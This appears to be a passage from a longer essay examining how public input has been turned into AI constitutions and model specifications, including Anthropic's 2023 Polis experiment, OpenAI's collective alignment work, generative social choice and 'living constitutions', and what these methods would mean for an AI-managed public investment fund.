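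The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data. A similar filter at a public fund would exclude many of its owners, including people like the Dutch shop workers who did not know their contributions were invested.

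Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers started with 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The organisers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests they thought training could not meet, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

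The organisers chose among the 275 statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group expected to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. The organisers worked down from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. In the invented example below, the larger group is exactly twice the size of the smaller.

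| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 | Out |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | In |

The more popular statement loses because the smaller group likes it less. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still "a kind of rule by the majority", since the chosen principles also govern people who reject them. That is true of the outcome, but a statement could be included only if at least 72 per cent of each group agreed with it, which is much more than a majority.

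Such a strict filter would remove most of what a fund's owners disagree about. "The fund should be honest about its costs" would pass easily, and anything about oil or weapons would probably fail. The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 88 per cent support in every group scores 0.77 with two groups and 0.68 with three, so whether it passes could depend on a technical setting.

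### From statements to training instructions

Three people merged similar statements by hand and settled their differences by discussion. Merging affected how much weight each idea had, as well as the length of the text. Training treated every principle alike, so ten versions of "be honest" would have counted about ten times as much as one. Anthropic's own text, however, was repetitive and used the word "harmless" six times.

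The organisers also reworded each statement to suit the training method, changing as little as they could. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The new wording always favours the more respectful reply, even when both replies are respectful enough to satisfy the original. This hardly matters when choosing between two chatbot replies, but it would matter in a fund. If "the fund should support clean energy" became "choose the investment that most supports clean energy", a manager who applied that to every purchase would end up owning only clean energy investments.

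The finished text had 75 clauses, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which used them to judge other models. About half of the text's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's version. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

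Huang and colleagues trained one model on each text and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well in language and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, but its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think it declined to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. Following instructions that the public agreed on can therefore make a model's answers less like the public's.

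Two questions that matter to a fund remained unanswered. Participants had voted on each statement separately, so they had not said what should happen when two conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model. They also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, only signs that its answers had moved in the expected direction. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

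### What the companies did next

The 2023 models are out of date, and Anthropic now trains Claude on a different document. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says this document describes the company's own vision for Claude's values, and warns that Claude's answers may not always match it. Company staff write the document, including Carlsmith (2026), who discusses his part in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the 2023 experiment proved that democratic input works, but that there is still no public mechanism with the authority to decide the principles.

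Anthropic has since asked far more people for their views. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025 about their hopes and fears. In 2026 the company surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who do not use AI. The Chinese article *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that 71 per cent wanted regulation of AI and 15 per cent trusted AI companies to regulate themselves. To turn hopes and fears into principles, and then into training instructions, somebody would have to make every decision the 2023 organisers made, with far more material.

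OpenAI has used public input to revise the Model Spec, an existing text that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) then described a fuller exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with a third of the participants in the United States. All of them could read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests, which OpenAI chose because people might reasonably disagree about the right answer.

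OpenAI then told a language model to rank the same replies by applying the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI tried two ways of drafting amendments to reduce them. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it raised the agreement score. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

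Internal reviewers decided which amendments to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that they clarified that the models may write political content for a broad audience. They did not adopt two things that participants had supported: political content tailored to particular people, because it could enable manipulation on a large scale, and erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off for more research. There is good reason to refuse tailored political content, since someone who ranks four replies to a single request cannot see what happens when millions of people make the same request. But by this account, public input led OpenAI to clarify the text, not to change the positions that participants disagreed with.

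OpenAI admits that it did not show its final proposals to the participants, who might not have recognised them. It also did not ask how they would trade off one principle against another. The 80 per cent figure depends partly on the model that did the ranking, because earlier training on human preferences probably shaped how it interpreted the Spec.

Since March 2026 there has been a better check on whether OpenAI's models follow the Spec, a set of tests that Guo and Wolfe (2026) published in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. A model could score perfectly on these tests even if the Spec misrepresented what the public had asked for. The step from public input to the Spec also needs a regular test, but so far it doesn't have one. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

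### A few statements in proportion to the population

Anthropic's organisers looked for statements that almost everyone accepted. Fish and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead aimed for a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents each sizeable body of opinion in proportion to its size.

Suppose 100 owners answer open questions about their fund, and the slate is to have five statements. Each statement should represent 20 owners. A language model predicts how strongly each owner would agree with any given statement, and it also writes new statements. The procedure first looks for a statement that a group of 20 owners would all strongly endorse. It then sets those 20 aside and repeats the search among the remaining owners until everyone has been assigned to a statement.

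Suppose 60 of the owners care only about return, 20 mainly want action on climate and 20 mainly want no weapons makers. The slate would contain three statements about return, one about climate and one about weapons. The group-aware score would probably exclude the last two because the largest group does not support them.

Fish and colleagues take their standard from the theory of electing committees. Its simplest version, justified representation, requires that if 20 of the 100 owners could all agree on some statement, the slate must include a statement that at least one of them accepts. They prove that their procedure meets standards of this kind if the model's answers are perfect, and then test how good the answers are. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), reports that the earlier work produced five statements representing Americans' views on how far chatbots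 should adapt to their users.

The organisers still make one large decision, the length of the slate. If it had four statements instead of five, a group would need 25 members to claim one, so neither the climate group nor the weapons group would be sure of a place.

A slate also can't serve as an instruction, because its statements may contradict one another. A fund could invest a fifth of its portfolio according to each statement, but that would bring back the problems of a divided fund. A more promising use of the slate is to supply the options for a ballot. Sponsors, ministers and fund boards have chosen the options in every vote described so far, and a slate drawn from the owners' answers would take some of that power from them.

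### Keeping the disagreement in the text

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark consider how a country such as Denmark might write a constitution for its own national language model. They propose recording disagreement in the constitution itself. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A provision is settled if discussion produced agreement. A contested provision has a main wording and one or more minority wordings, with a note of who supported each and why. An underdetermined provision contains a gap that the drafters left on purpose, for example where the laws of two countries conflict.

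To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, be held by a recognisable group and concern values, not facts that evidence could settle. The same people must draft both the main wording and the minority's, since otherwise the minority's might be less well written. The body would regularly review contested provisions and could make a minority wording the main one, and the record would show if the same group lost every time.

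Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-meaning members held three quarters of the seats in the deliberative body. This suggests the process can withstand some sabotage, though it would lose that protection if members were chosen badly. The simulation does not show that real citizens would accept the text.

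They leave the people who train and deploy the model to decide how it handles a contested provision. The model could describe both positions, follow the main wording, or refer the question to a person. A fund has fewer choices because it either owns shares in a company that makes nuclear weapons or does not. An AI manager would therefore have to follow the main wording or refer the decision to its board. Even so, Norway's next ethics review would be better informed if the guidelines recorded who had wanted the nuclear exception, who had opposed it, and why.

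### When the system manages money

The food charity's method would suit a fund best because it produces numbers. Citizens could compare pairs of portfolios. One might have an expected return of 4.0 per cent and emissions of 100 tonnes a year for every €100,000 invested, and the other 3.8 per cent and 60 tonnes. Someone who found it hard to choose between them would value avoiding 40 tonnes at roughly €200, or €5 a tonne.

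A simple weighted score gives every tonne of carbon the same value, so it would have misrepresented the Dutch investors who would pay about as much for half a tonne as for five. Lee and colleagues found that a simple model predicted their participants' choices better than more complicated ones, but they were studying drives across Pittsburgh. A fund would have to repeat that comparison with its own citizens and with amounts as large as those it deals in.

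Mistakes in the instructions would also be hard to detect from a fund's results. Suppose a careless rewording lowers a $1 trillion fund's return by 0.3 percentage points a year, or $3 billion, and the gap between the fund's return and its benchmark's normally varies by about 2 points from year to year. The average shortfall would reach twice its standard error (2 points divided by the square root of the number of years) only after (2 × 2 ÷ 0.3)² years, or nearly 180.

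The portfolio would reveal the mistake much sooner. Anyone can compare the fund's holdings with a rule about what it may hold, and a regulator could do so every day. Officials could also test a draft before adopting it, as the researchers did with the 1,760 donations. They would apply it to the investments available over the past ten years, publish what the fund would have bought and sold, and ask the citizens whose answers went into the draft whether this was what they meant. Neither Anthropic in 2023 nor OpenAI in 2025 took that last step. Officials would need to omit those years' returns from the question or present them with great care, because a decade in which oil shares did badly makes any ban on them look as if it cost nothing.

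A fund that used copies of the same language model to summarise citizens' answers, draft the mandate and manage the money could also repeat the same mistake at every step. If the model tended to interpret "responsible" as "low-carbon", all three copies would probably do so, and a fourth copy checking their work would miss the error. To avoid this, the fund would have to give at least some of those jobs to different models or to people.
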